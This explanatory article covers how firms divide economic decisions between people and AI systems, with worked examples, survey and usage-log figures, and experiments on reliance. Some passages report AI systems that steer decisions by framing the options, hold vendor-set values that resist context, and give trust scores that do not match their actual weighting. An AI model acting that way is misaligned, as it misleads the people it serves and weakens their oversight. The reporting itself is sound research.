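# How AI systems and people share economic decisions in firms, markets and governments

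## What an AI system contributes to an economic decision

Firms and governments use artificial intelligence (AI) in decisions about prices, credit, hiring, purchasing, investment and public money. Some systems only forecast, for example, how many customers will come or how likely a borrower is to repay. Others recommend an action, which a person may accept, change or reject. AI agents take actions themselves, such as placing an order or changing a price. The firm or public body that uses a system is called its deployer, to distinguish it from the developer that built it.

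When a business decision involves an AI system, a person and the system usually each make part of it, because the decision consists of several tasks and the deployer can hand over some of them and keep the rest.

### The steps of a decision

A grocer must decide on Thursday whether to order extra strawberries for Saturday. She gathers information about past sales, the weather forecast and what is already in the cold room. She predicts demand and lists her options, which may be only to order extra or not. She weighs the outcomes, comparing what she would gain if the fruit sells with what she would lose if it rots. Then she approves the purchase, acts by sending the order, and checks the result on Sunday. In a small shop, one person does all seven steps and hardly notices that they are separate. In a supermarket chain, analysts, buyers and store managers may already divide them.

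Other writers divide the process differently. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), writing about automation in general, distinguished four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each to a different extent. MIT CISR's *Designing Decision Rights for AI*, a 2026 briefing that draws on thirty interviews with executives, divides the process into framing, acting and learning. Framing covers the work before any data arrives, such as defining the problem, the constraints and what would count as success. Of the grocer's seven steps, predicting outcomes and weighing them are the most important to distinguish for what follows.

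### Three ways to divide the steps

Most of the ways deployers combine people and AI come close to one of three arrangements: the AI advises, it acts after a person approves, or it acts alone.

| Step | AI advises | AI acts after approval | AI acts alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | AI, plus what the person knows | Mostly AI | AI |
| Predicting | AI | AI | AI |
| Listing options | AI or person | AI | AI, within limits a person set |
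| Weighing outcomes | Person | AI applies values a person chose earlier; the reviewer can revisit them | AI applies values a person chose earlier |
| Approving | Person | Person, for each case | Nobody, for each case |
| Acting | Person | AI | AI |
| Checking results | Person | Person | Person, after the event |

The last column describes delegation, in which the system carries out decisions without a person approving each one. The middle column depends on human review, in which a person checks what the AI proposes and can change or stop it. An override occurs when a reviewer departs from the recommendation.

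One New Zealand, a telecommunications company that MIT CISR studied, runs all three at once. An AI agent analyses network data and recommends how to manage power use, but people make the decision because it trades reliability against cost and customer experience. Another agent builds customer audiences for marketing campaigns, which the marketing team reviews before launch. In the company's app, agents resolve more than 60 percent of customers' questions. Management set one absolute rule for customer interactions, that the company must never get a price wrong, and used it to separate the decisions it would automate from those that need a person. The company has steadily automated more of its network operations, and marketing teams may give the audience agent more autonomy as their confidence grows. This account comes from the company's own executives, so it is better evidence of how a firm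 divides the work than of how well that division performs.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats an agent's autonomy as a design decision separate from its capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a weak one can run unattended on a narrow task. The paper defines five levels by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An operator directs the work, and an observer can only monitor it. The name "approver" is the most likely to mislead, because this user's approval is needed only in specified risky situations and routine cases go ahead without it. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses the same five levels to sort agents by risk, and traces such scales back to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely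 operated undersea equipment.

When the decision is a quantity, an organisation can also delegate it partly. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, models the final decision as a weighted average of the AI's recommendation and a reference recommendation that the organisation has validated independently. Suppose the AI recommends that a grocer order 100 crates of strawberries, and her usual rule gives 60. She orders 70 if she gives the AI's recommendation a weight of one quarter, and 80 if she gives it one half.

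### Prediction and judgement

The economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) distinguish prediction from judgement in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*. Prediction uses known information to generate new information, here an estimate of how likely each outcome is. Judgement means working out how much each outcome matters. This takes time and effort, and more data about Saturday's demand can't replace it.

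Put numbers on the grocer's choice. Extra stock earns her $10 if demand is high and loses her $30 if demand is low. If she orders nothing extra, she neither gains nor loses. Write p for the chance of high demand. The expected value of ordering is then

10p − 30(1 − p),

which is positive only when p is greater than 30/(10 + 30), or 75 percent. At a forecast of 80 percent the order is worth $2 on average. At 70 percent it loses $2 on average, even though high demand is still much the likelier outcome.

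The AI supplies p, the probability that demand will be high. The 75 percent threshold depends only on the $10 and the $30, which are less certain than they look. The $10 may not include the loss of customers who go elsewhere for good when they find an empty shelf. If the grocer values that loss at another $10, extra stock is worth $20 when demand is high, the threshold falls to 60 percent, and the 70 percent forecast is high enough to justify buying. Similarly, the $30 may not include the cost of disposing of rotten fruit or some discomfort about waste. If it should be $50 and the $10 is unchanged, the threshold rises above 83 percent, and even the 80 percent forecast is too low. Whoever sets the $30 therefore influences the decision without changing the forecast, and perhaps without seeing it.

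The forecast matters only when it crosses the threshold. A better model that moves p from 40 to 70 percent leaves the original order unchanged. In the baseline model of Agrawal and colleagues, even a perfect forecast has no value to someone who has not worked out the payoffs, because she chooses the safe option whatever the forecast. They find that prediction and judgement usually make each other more valuable, partly because a good forecast means the decision-maker need not think through situations that will not arise.

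When the AI acts alone, somebody has already made the judgement and written it into the system, in this case as a rule to order whenever p exceeds 75 percent. This is easiest for common situations, where people already know the best action. Agrawal and colleagues speculate that it is also easy for the rarest ones, since a person who cannot predict anything useful will fall back on a default, and a machine can apply a default just as well. People would then still decide the cases in between, such as a festival held every few years, which the system can predict but for which nobody has written a rule.

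In that 2019 model only people can exercise judgement, but this assumption has since weakened. In *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) now divide judgement into two kinds. Payoff judgement is knowing which action suits a given situation, and opportunity judgement is noticing that there is something to start or improve. They say that generative AI, which produces text and other content, provides aspects of both. A language model with access to the grocer's accounts can propose a figure for the $30 and give reasons for it. She may well accept the figure, in which case the system has done part of the weighing too.

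The values behind an AI system's recommendation may come from the vendor that trained it. *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) describes three levels of control over a commercial language model. The vendor trains the model towards certain values (alignment), the organisation configures its instructions and workflow, and the user asks the questions. Organisations can adjust only the second and third. Park gave models 20 business decisions with two options each and varied the circumstances to see whether the recommendations changed. The aligned version of Meta's Llama was much less able to shift its recommendation than the version from before alignment training, even when the context gave a legitimate reason to. Ranking tasks showed that alignment also changed the priority the model gave to different stakeholders. The Llama comparison isolates the effect of alignment training fairly well.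 The evidence for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models is indirect, because Park could observe their rigidity but had no unaligned versions for comparison.

The finding probably matters more for decisions in which nobody writes the values down than for a choice like the strawberry order, where the grocer can type in her own $30. If someone asks a model to "recommend which supplier to drop", the model is left to weigh cost against loyalty.

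### Formal and real authority

The person who approves a decision is not necessarily the one who controls it. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the recognised right to make a decision, from real authority, effective control over what is decided. The paper is about human bosses and subordinates, and its main idea is that real authority depends on who has the information.

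In Aghion and Tirole's model, a boss and a subordinate each try to learn which of several projects is worth doing. The boss succeeds with probability E and the subordinate with probability e. A boss who has learned the payoffs picks the project she likes best, whatever the subordinate proposes. A boss who has learned nothing approves the subordinate's proposal, because choosing blindly could be far worse and their interests overlap at least partly. The subordinate therefore has real authority in a fraction (1 − E)e of cases, though the boss always keeps the right to refuse.

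In an example with invented numbers, an AI system takes the subordinate's place. A purchasing manager has time to understand one order in five (E = 0.2), and the system has a usable recommendation nine times in ten (e = 0.9). The manager really decides 20 percent of the orders. The system decides 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 percent, and in the remaining 8 percent neither knows enough, so no order goes out. The manager signs every order that goes out, and her signature looks the same whether or not she understood the order.

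Even a diligent manager can sensibly approve a system's recommendations unread if they are nearly as good as her own best choice. The danger comes from differences between the system's objective and hers. A human subordinate may favour a project because it helps his career. Similarly, the supplier of a grocer's ordering system might have tuned it to prevent empty shelves, in which case it will recommend more stock than the grocer's own costs justify.

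Aghion and Tirole identify conditions that shift real authority to subordinates, and two of them, overload and urgency, fit AI closely. A boss who oversees too many decisions learns too little about each. When delay reduces profit, she investigates only briefly, and if she trusts the proposal enough, she does not check it at all. A system that produces hundreds of recommendations a day, each needing a decision within the hour, creates both conditions.

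Human subordinates show more initiative when the boss interferes less, which partly compensates the firm for its loss of control. Software needs no such encouragement, so a firm that overloads its reviewers with AI recommendations loses control without gaining that benefit. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts the model to AI, and in that version the firm has to worry about the human's effort.

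Real authority also depends on when a person can step in. Aghion and Tirole describe "contingent delegation", in which the subordinate acts without prior approval and the boss can stop the project later, at a cost. Letting an AI act alone under supervision is similar. If cancelling a strawberry order costs $15, the grocer will cancel to avoid a $30 loss but will let a $10 mistake stand. She can still cancel any order, but the system's decision stands in practice whenever the mistake would lose her less than the cancellation fee.

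Control over the list of options can matter more than any of this. Park points out that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even where managers keep final approval. Suppose the forecast for Saturday is 60 percent and the system lists two options, extra stock or none. The grocer's threshold is 75 percent, so she correctly declines. But the wholesaler would also have sold her the fruit on sale-or-return terms, cutting the possible loss from $30 to $10 and the threshold to 50 percent. That order was worth $2 on average. Although she had the right to decide and calculated correctly, the outcome still depended on which options the system listed. Summaries raise the same problem, as does triage, which determines which cases reach a manager.

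The same technology can also help the manager. Park notes that managers can use these systems to explore trade-offs and try out alternatives at a fraction of what human advisers would cost. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, this raises E, but only if the manager learns something that doesn't just restate the recommendation she is supposed to be checking.

Aghion and Tirole suggest that an outsider could gauge who has real authority by counting how often the boss overrules the subordinate, with a correction for proposals the subordinate never makes because he expects a refusal. Override rates for AI need the same caution. A rate near zero may mean that nobody is checking the recommendations, that the recommendations are good, or that the developer tuned the system on past approvals, so that it proposes only what managers already accept.

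### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

In Aghion and Tirole's model, the boss relies on her subordinate exactly as much as she should, given what she knows, but real reviewers may rely on a system too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to discount an algorithm's output even when it is better than the alternative, often after seeing it make a mistake. Experiments on how people use advice, some of which Dixon reviews, have found both over-reliance and under-reliance.

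Approving a machine's recommendation without checking it can be reasonable, because judgement takes time. *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018) shows that people will delegate some decisions to machines even where human input would have improved them. Skipping a check becomes automation bias when the check was quick and worth making. A grocer makes this mistake if she knows that roadworks will close her street on Saturday but approves the extra strawberries because the screen shows 80 percent.

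Algorithm aversion is harder to spot because it can look like learning from experience. The grocer orders on an 80 percent forecast of high demand, loses $30 when demand is low, and stops using the system. But demand will be low one time in five even if an 80 percent forecast is accurate, so she can learn almost nothing from one bad Saturday. She would need to count how many of all the days with an 80 percent forecast were busy. Dixon builds a similar rule into the delegation model, where the weight on the AI should depend mainly on its validated record and the risk involved, and much less on its self-reported confidence.

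## How many business decisions AI already makes

Nobody has counted how many business decisions AI makes. The closest figure comes from IBM Institute for Business Value's *Rewiring the C-suite* (2026), in which chief executives of mostly very large organisations estimate that AI makes 25 percent of operational decisions without human intervention. Other evidence covers only parts of the question. Surveys of representative samples of firms show how many use AI at all, and AI developers' logs show how often people let an agent act without approving each step. The results look inconsistent mainly because these sources measure different things.

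### Surveys of ordinary firms

Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, put the same questions to executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. They worked with the central banks of the first three countries and with Macquarie University in Australia. The American and British panels recruit their members by telephone, which lets staff confirm who they are, and do not pay them. This is an advantage because, according to one estimate the paper cites, impostors can make up as much as 80 percent of respondents in paid online surveys of executives.

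Executives ticked the technologies their firm currently used from a list that included text generation with large language models, data processing with machine learning, visual content creation, robotics and autonomous vehicles. On average, 69 percent of firms used at least one, ranging from 59 percent in Australia to 78 percent in the United States. Text generation was the most common use, at 41 percent of firms. About 30 percent used machine learning to process data, which probably includes most forecasting and credit scoring. A bakery that writes its newsletter with a chatbot counts as a user, as does a lender whose model approves loans, so the 69 percent is roughly a ceiling on the share of firms in which AI has any part in decisions. It does not measure how many decisions AI has a part in.

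Even as a measure of use, the figure depends heavily on the survey. Yotzov and colleagues note that the US Census Bureau found only 18 percent of American businesses using AI in December 2025, a month after they had found 78 percent in their own American panel. McKinsey, a consultancy, found that 88 percent of organisations used it in at least one business function. Yotzov and colleagues attribute such gaps to timing, question wording, the mix of firms and who answers. Timing can't explain much of the difference between 18 and 78 percent. A checklist probably reminds executives of uses they would otherwise forget, and small firms, which use AI less, may count for more in the Census figure.

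The executives also reported how much they used AI themselves in a typical working week. About 28 percent did not use it at all, 41 percent used it for up to an hour, and only 7 percent used it for more than five hours. The average was about 1.5 hours. These figures help show how much senior managers use AI as an adviser, but not how much firms delegate to it, because a system that reprices goods every night takes up none of the chief executive's time.

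More than 90 percent of executives reported that AI had no effect on employment at their firm over the previous three years, and 89 percent reported no effect on sales per employee. These answers make it less likely that AI had taken over many important decisions at the typical firm, since somebody would probably have noticed a difference. They don't rule out a good deal of delegation, because an AI system that places the same orders a buyer would have placed might not change employment or sales per employee.

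Adoption is rising quickly. In the British panel, the only one with an earlier survey wave, the share of firms using AI rose from 61 to 71 percent in less than a year, and the time senior executives spent using it rose from 0.9 to 1.4 hours a week. Figures from the winter of 2025–26 are therefore likely to understate use at the end of 2026.

For *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 750 US finance executives about their firms' spending on AI. Most of the executives belong to a regular panel that Duke University runs with two Federal Reserve banks. More than half of the firms had already invested in AI, but over 40 percent had not done so in 2025, most often because they thought the technology was too immature. The median firm had 118 employees and expected to spend $35,000 on AI in 2026. The mean was $8.3 million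 because a few very large firms spend far more than the rest. Small firms spend mainly on running costs such as software subscriptions, while large firms also buy hardware and develop their own tools.

The same survey gives a reason to be cautious about executives' impressions. Executives said, when asked directly, that AI had raised labour productivity by an average of 1.8 percent in 2025. Their answers about revenue and employment implied a much smaller gain, about 0.8 percent in finance and other high-skill services and 0.4 percent elsewhere. Baslandze and colleagues think the extra revenue will probably come later, and that revenue doesn't capture some improvements in quality. They may well be right. Still, impressions of productivity can at least be compared with other numbers, which usually don't exist for the share of decisions that AI makes.

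### Surveys by companies that sell AI

IBM, which sells AI systems and advice on using them, surveyed 2,000 chief executives and equivalent leaders with the research firm Oxford Economics between February and April 2026. Their organisations had a median annual revenue or budget of $5.8 billion, more than 120 times the revenue of the median firm in the survey by Baslandze and colleagues. The executives put AI's share of operational decisions at 25 percent in 2026 and expected it to reach 48 percent by 2030. The study's examples of these decisions are pricing updates, inventory allocation, rerouting shipments and fixing technical faults.

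The study refers to operational decisions in general, but the press release from IBM (2026) limits both percentages to operational decisions "where consistency and guardrails can be codified". If half of a company's operational decisions are of that kind, 25 percent of them is only 12.5 percent of all its operational decisions. The narrower version fits the examples better and is safer to use.

The meaning of a percentage of decisions is also unclear. Suppose that in one week a supermarket chain places 990 stock orders worth $500 each and signs ten supplier contracts worth $1 million each. If AI places all the orders and people sign all the contracts, AI makes 99 percent of the decisions but controls less than 5 percent of the money. A chief executive asked for a figure could have either measure in mind, or something in between. Some may also count older software that reorders stock whenever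 it falls below a fixed level as AI.

The forecast for 2030 deserves less weight than the estimate for 2026. In 2024, nearly half of the chief executives IBM surveyed expected that advanced AI would mainly be driving growth at their companies by 2026. In 2026, 10 percent said it was. IBM had changed its definition of advanced AI from generative AI to AI agents, so part of the shortfall may be because the new definition is harder to meet. Nearly three quarters now expect AI to be driving growth by 2030.

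Companies that sell software for building or running AI sponsored three other surveys. Semafor's *AI deployment in businesses outpaces trust, study finds* (2026) covers one by SAS, Fortune (2025) covers one by Workato and Amazon Web Services, and Dayanand's *AI agents run companies, but do data chiefs actually trust them?* covers one that Harris Poll conducted for Dataiku.

| Sponsor | Reported by | Respondents | Answers |
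|---|---|---|---|
| SAS | Semafor | 2,700 decision-makers in 28 countries | Nearly 90% say agents play some decision-making role; 66% trust them |
| Workato and Amazon Web Services | Fortune | 603 business and technology leaders | 43% trust agents only with limited or routine tasks; 39% keep them to supervised uses or noncore processes |
| Dataiku | Dayanand | 800 senior executives | 86% rely on agents in daily workflows; 72% would approve an agent's critical decisions without being able to review its reasoning |

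Companies look cautious in the second row and reckless in the third, but the wording of the questions probably accounts for a lot of the difference. An agent that sorts invoices plays "some decision-making role", so it is easy to say yes to SAS's question, and a company can rely on an agent in a workflow without letting it decide anything. The answers about explanations are harder to reconcile. In the SAS survey, the most common reason for overriding an AI system was that its decision was not explained well enough, yet most of Dataiku's respondents would approve critical decisions with no explanation. People may be stricter in practice than they say they would be, or the two samples may differ.

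### What usage logs record

Usage logs record what people did, so they don't depend on executives' impressions. The most detailed public analysis is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Much of it concerns Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. At the time, users had to approve each action unless they changed the settings. Users with fewer than 50 previous sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions, and those with about 750 did so in more than 40 percent.

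Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. A turn is one stretch of work, from when the agent starts to when it stops. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action beforehand to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. The median turn lasts around 45 seconds, although the very longest nearly doubled to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Changing habits may not fully explain the rise in automatic approval, because people who reach 750 sessions within a few months of signing up are unusually keen users and may have been more willing to delegate from the start.

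Anthropic has since changed the default. According to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on individual and team plans stopped asking for approval of each action on 14 August 2026. An automated check allows safe actions and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. After repeated blocks, the software goes back to asking the user. In late October the company announced the same default for most of its Claude apps and said it would notify large organisations on its enterprise plan before the change reached them.

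Under the old default, users had to choose to give up approval, so the rate of automatic approval was some guide to trust. Under the new one, users who never open the settings also delegate, so logs from after August 2026 will show much more delegation even if nobody's opinion of the agent has changed.

Anthropic's February analysis also covered nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73 percent of them, and only 0.8 percent appeared irreversible. The remaining 27 percent is close to the 25 percent in IBM's survey only by coincidence, because IBM's figure is about decisions at large companies, while Anthropic counted actions as small as editing a line of code. Anthropic used Claude to classify the actions and could not see whether a customer's staff reviewed the results afterwards.

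Nearly half of those actions were software engineering. Business intelligence, customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each made up a few percent at most. One group of agents was trading cryptocurrency for profit, with an average autonomy score of 7.7 out of 10, but Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real. Some programming comes close to a commercial decision. At the software company Adobe, an agent in auto mode builds and checks the web pages that show prices and promotions in more than 90 countries. Its job is only to display the prices correctly, and engineers review the finished changes.

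Programmers probably delegate at higher rates than people who make purchases or approve loans, because programmers can usually test an agent's work before using it and restore the old version if it fails. A grocer, by contrast, can't return unsold strawberries. Still, a stock order that follows a fixed rule may be easier to hand over than most programming. Claude Code users are also unusual in how much they use AI. According to a later Anthropic report, they average 20 hours a week with the tool, more than thirteen times as long as the executives in the four-country survey spend with AI of any kind.

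### Why the figures differ

A hypothetical supermarket chain could match most of these figures at once. It is among the 69 percent that use AI, but its sales per employee have not changed yet. Its chief executive consults a chatbot for an hour and a half a week. Software reorders stock and updates prices overnight, which accounts for a quarter of operational decisions, and its programmers let a coding agent run unattended in two out of five sessions.

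The one-quarter figure can't be assumed to hold for firms in general, because it comes from companies with billions of dollars in revenue. Many smaller firms had spent nothing on AI by the end of 2025. A firm of 118 people with a few software subscriptions may delegate hardly any decisions to AI.

It also doesn't cover strategic decisions. In IBM's survey, 64 percent of chief executives were comfortable making major strategic decisions based on AI-generated input, but in those cases the AI advises and a person decides. In Anthropic's records of other companies' agents, people were involved in 87 percent of individual actions on the simplest tasks and 67 percent on complex ones. A complex task can involve hundreds of steps, and approving each one quickly becomes impractical.

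Stated and observed behaviour seem to differ most on overrides. In the SAS survey, 97.2 percent of users said they override AI recommendations at least sometimes, according to Cyprus Mail's *Firms with trusted AI practices report stronger returns, study finds* (2026). IT-Online's *For insurers, AI value depends on trust, transparency* (2026) adds that nearly 80 percent of respondents said their organisations override more than a tenth of agents' decisions, and nearly a third said more than 30 percent. Claude Code's users, by contrast, rejected only 3 percent of requests for permission to take a single action, though they rejected 39 percent of the whole plans the agent presented for approval.

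These numbers conflict less than they appear to. Suppose a task involves one plan and 30 requests for permission, and users reject each independently at the rates Anthropic observed. They would reject about 4 percent of these items overall, but would reject at least one in about three quarters of tasks. Survey respondents are more likely to remember the tasks than the individual clicks, and they may be describing colleagues' work. Interpreting an override rate therefore requires knowing whether it refers to steps, plans or finished decisions.

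Counting overrides also misses the influence AI has before a person decides. *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 50 professional analysts. In 86 percent of cases, they chose the option that the agent had been randomly assigned to favour. They were free to choose differently, so a survey of decisions made "without human intervention" would count none of these choices.

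## What people do with an AI recommendation

The agent in Anthropic's trial favoured options at random, but an ordinary recommendation carries information, so following it is often sensible. How often depends on how accurate the AI and the person are, and whether they tend to make the same mistakes. For numerical forecasts, a standard formula uses these quantities to calculate the best weight to put on the AI's forecast. That weight is a benchmark for judging how much people actually rely on the AI.

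### How much weight the AI deserves

A grocer and her AI system each forecast how many crates of strawberries she will sell on Saturday. Neither forecast is too high or too low on average. The grocer's typical error (standard deviation), σH, is 10 crates and the system's, σA, is 6. The correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the two always err together.

She can combine the forecasts by putting a weight w on the system's and 1 − w on her own. The typical error of the combination is the square root of

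w²σA² + (1 − w)²σH² + 2w(1 − w)ρσHσA,

and the weight that makes it smallest is

w = (σH² − ρσHσA) / (σH² + σA² − 2ρσHσA).

If ρ = 0, the best weight on the system is 100/136, or 74 percent, and the error falls to 5.1 crates. This is lower than the system's error alone, even though the grocer's own forecasts are much worse, because her errors sometimes cancel the system's. If ρ = 0.6, perhaps because both forecasts rely on the same sales records, the best weight is 64/64, so she should use the system's forecast alone. Weighting the two forecasts equally in this case would give an error of 7.2 crates.

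| Weight on the AI | Typical error if ρ = 0 | Typical error if ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (grocer alone) | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 25% | 7.6 | 8.5 |
| 50% | 5.8 | 7.2 |
| 74% | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| 100% (AI alone) | 6.0 | 6.0 |

The less accurate forecaster stops being useful when ρ reaches σA/σH, which is 0.6 here. The grocer's contribution therefore depends on both her accuracy and how different her information is from the system's. A mediocre forecaster who talks to customers can improve a good system even when a better forecaster who reads the same sales figures as the system might not.

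To estimate ρ, she would need a record of both forecasts, with her own written down before she sees the system's. The formula also gives the same weight every Saturday, but if she knows that roadworks will close her street this week, she should trust her own forecast more than usual.

Researchers can work out the weight people actually give an AI's forecast from how far they move towards it. Someone who moves a quarter of the way has given it a weight of 25 percent. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu, 2026) cites studies that put the weight managers give AI advice at between 25 and 30 percent. That would be far too low for the grocer. A weight of about a quarter suits someone who usually forecasts better than the system. If the grocer's typical error were 6 and the system's 10, with unrelated errors, the best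 weight on the system would be 26 percent.

AI systems can also weight forecasts wrongly. In *Human aversion?*, Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4 combine pairs of forecasts and varied whether the forecasts' sources were labelled. When the forecasters had similar past errors, GPT-4 gave forecasts labelled as human 1.2 to 1.5 percentage points less weight than unlabelled ones. This bias is small, but the trust scores GPT-4 reported did not reliably match the weights it used, so a firm could not detect the bias just by asking the model for those scores.

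### Whether the pair beats the AI alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people performed alone, how well the AI performed alone, and how well the two performed together. On average, the pair did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone.

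The average combines two opposite results. Where people were better than the AI, the pair beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI was better, the pair fell short of it by 0.54. One study found both results using the same interface and an AI that was right 73 percent of the time on each task. People alone spotted fake hotel reviews with 55 percent accuracy. With the AI's help they reached 69 percent, still below the 73 percent they would have reached by accepting its every answer. On photographs of birds, people alone scored 81 percent and the pair scored 90 percent.

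Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when the AI is wrong. That is plausible, but the habit of moving a quarter of the way toward the AI's forecast would create much the same split in numerical forecasts, even if people could not tell good advice from bad. If a grocer's error is 10, the AI's is 6 and the errors are uncorrelated, this habit gives her an error of 7.6, which is better than she does alone but worse than the AI. If her error is 6 and the AI's is 10, the same habit gives 5.1, which is better than either alone. Both explanations may be partly right.

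One objection is that the comparison sets a demanding standard. A firm doesn't always know in advance whether the person or the AI will be better, and it may have legal or ethical reasons to keep a person involved, in which case the combination only needs to beat the unaided person. The experiments also predate most current models, so the overall average is now mainly of historical interest. The split is likely to hold for longer, because it depends on the relative accuracy of the person and the AI rather than on any particular model.

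Two popular remedies, having the AI explain its answer or state its confidence, did not significantly improve how pairs performed. The type of task mattered more. When people chose from a fixed set of options, the pair did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.27 standard deviations. When they created something, such as a text or an image, the pair did better by 0.19, although with only 34 results this gain could be due to chance. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then picked an answer. Only three experiments assigned the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance, as the grocer would if she let the system predict demand and weighed the outcomes herself.

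### When people know something the AI does not

The best reason to override a recommendation is private information, meaning relevant information that the person has and the system lacks. Hiring managers should often have some because they interview the candidates. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) examines how managers used such information at 15 firms that hired for similar low-skilled service jobs, comparable to data entry or call-centre work.

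The firms had introduced an online test. An algorithm compared each applicant's answers with how earlier hires had performed on the job and rated the applicant green, yellow or red. Managers could still hire whomever they liked. The test was informative, since workers hired after its introduction stayed in their jobs substantially longer. Longer stays mattered to the firms because the median worker left after 99 days, having spent the first several weeks in paid training.

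Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a manager hired a lower-rated applicant, such as a yellow, while a higher-rated one, such as a green, went unhired. Among managers with similar applicants, those who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. Their hires should have been better if managers made exceptions only when they had learned something useful in the interview. Exceptions also showed no link to higher output per hour at the firms that measured it, so the managers were not trading length of service for productivity.

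The study was observational, and its data did not include job offers, so a manager whose green applicants all turned the job down would look like someone who had overruled the test. Hoffman and colleagues tried to limit this problem in several ways, and the result held. Some managers probably learned things in interviews that justified an exception, but on average bias and misjudgement outweighed that information.

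*AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (Almog, 2025) reviews similar evidence from other professions. In one bail court, 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Radiologists given an AI's predictions did not improve on average, partly because they were overconfident and partly because of correlation neglect, which means treating two opinions as independent when they rest on the same evidence. If ρ is really 0.6, a grocer who neglects correlation would still use the 74 percent weight, and her error would be 6.4 crates, slightly more than if she ignored her own forecast.

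Child-protection workers did better than the hiring managers. An algorithm's help improved their decisions about whether to send an investigator to a family that someone had reported. The algorithm had learned only from families' backgrounds, while the workers also had the details of the call. The workers knew this, and their training covered what they could judge better than the algorithm. The hiring managers also had information of their own, but they couldn't tell from the test which of their impressions it had already taken into account. This may explain much of the difference in results, though the two settings differ in many other ways.

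A person can sometimes tell the system what it is missing instead of overriding it. Ozturk Birim and colleagues wrote 30 business scenarios that contained gaps and contradictions. In one, a company's constitution banned features that create psychological dependency, while an investor wanted users to come back every day. Three management experts answered model-generated clarifying questions, for example by ruling that the ban took priority. Gemini 2.5 Pro's advice then scored higher, especially on keeping to the stated constraints. In the dependency example, though, the clarification improved the model's reasons and its plan for carrying out the option but did not change which option it recommended.

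### When both have the same information

If a person and an AI see exactly the same problem, the person can improve on the AI only by reasoning better or by catching its mistakes. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested how well people do this in three experiments with 1,372 participants. Participants answered seven puzzles in which a wrong answer tends to come to mind first. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

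Some participants could consult a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, each time with a short, confident explanation. In the first experiment, people without the chatbot got 45.8 percent of the puzzles right. People with access to it got 71.0 percent right when it was right and 31.5 percent when it was wrong. They consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed it 92.7 percent of the time when it was right and 79.8 percent when it was wrong.

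Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. Participants in their study overrode wrong answers more often than right ones, so they had some ability to tell them apart, but they missed about four out of five errors.

Still, access to the chatbot helped on balance. If people kept using it in the same way, they would do better with it than without it as long as it was right more than about 36 percent of the time. With a chatbot that was right 95 percent of the time, they would get about 69 percent of the puzzles right, and they would lose far more by not consulting it than by believing its rare mistakes. The 69 percent figure is only a rough guide, because people would probably consult a better chatbot more often. So a high rate of acceptance is a problem mainly when people accept wrong answers as readily as right ones, especially if the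 errors do serious harm.

People's confidence was a poor guide to whether they had made a mistake. Participants with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77 percent, compared with 65 percent for those without it, and the number of wrong answers the chatbot gave them made no significant difference to their confidence. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports a related effect, even when the advice is wrong and people earn money for accuracy. In a business, saying "I don't know" often leads someone to seek more information.

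A 30-second time limit lowered accuracy whether the chatbot was right or wrong, but money and feedback helped. In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They overrode 42 percent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20 percent in the control group. They also followed slightly more of its right answers, so they had become more selective and not just more suspicious. Even so, they got only 45.5 percent of the puzzles right when the chatbot was wrong, compared with 64.2 percent on a puzzle they had to solve without it.

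Shaw and Nave introduced the payments and the feedback together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Feedback this quick is also rare at work. A grocer learns on Sunday whether she ordered too much, but a manager may wait months to find out whether a new employee was a good choice, and never learns how the rejected applicants would have done.

### Business plans and market forecasts

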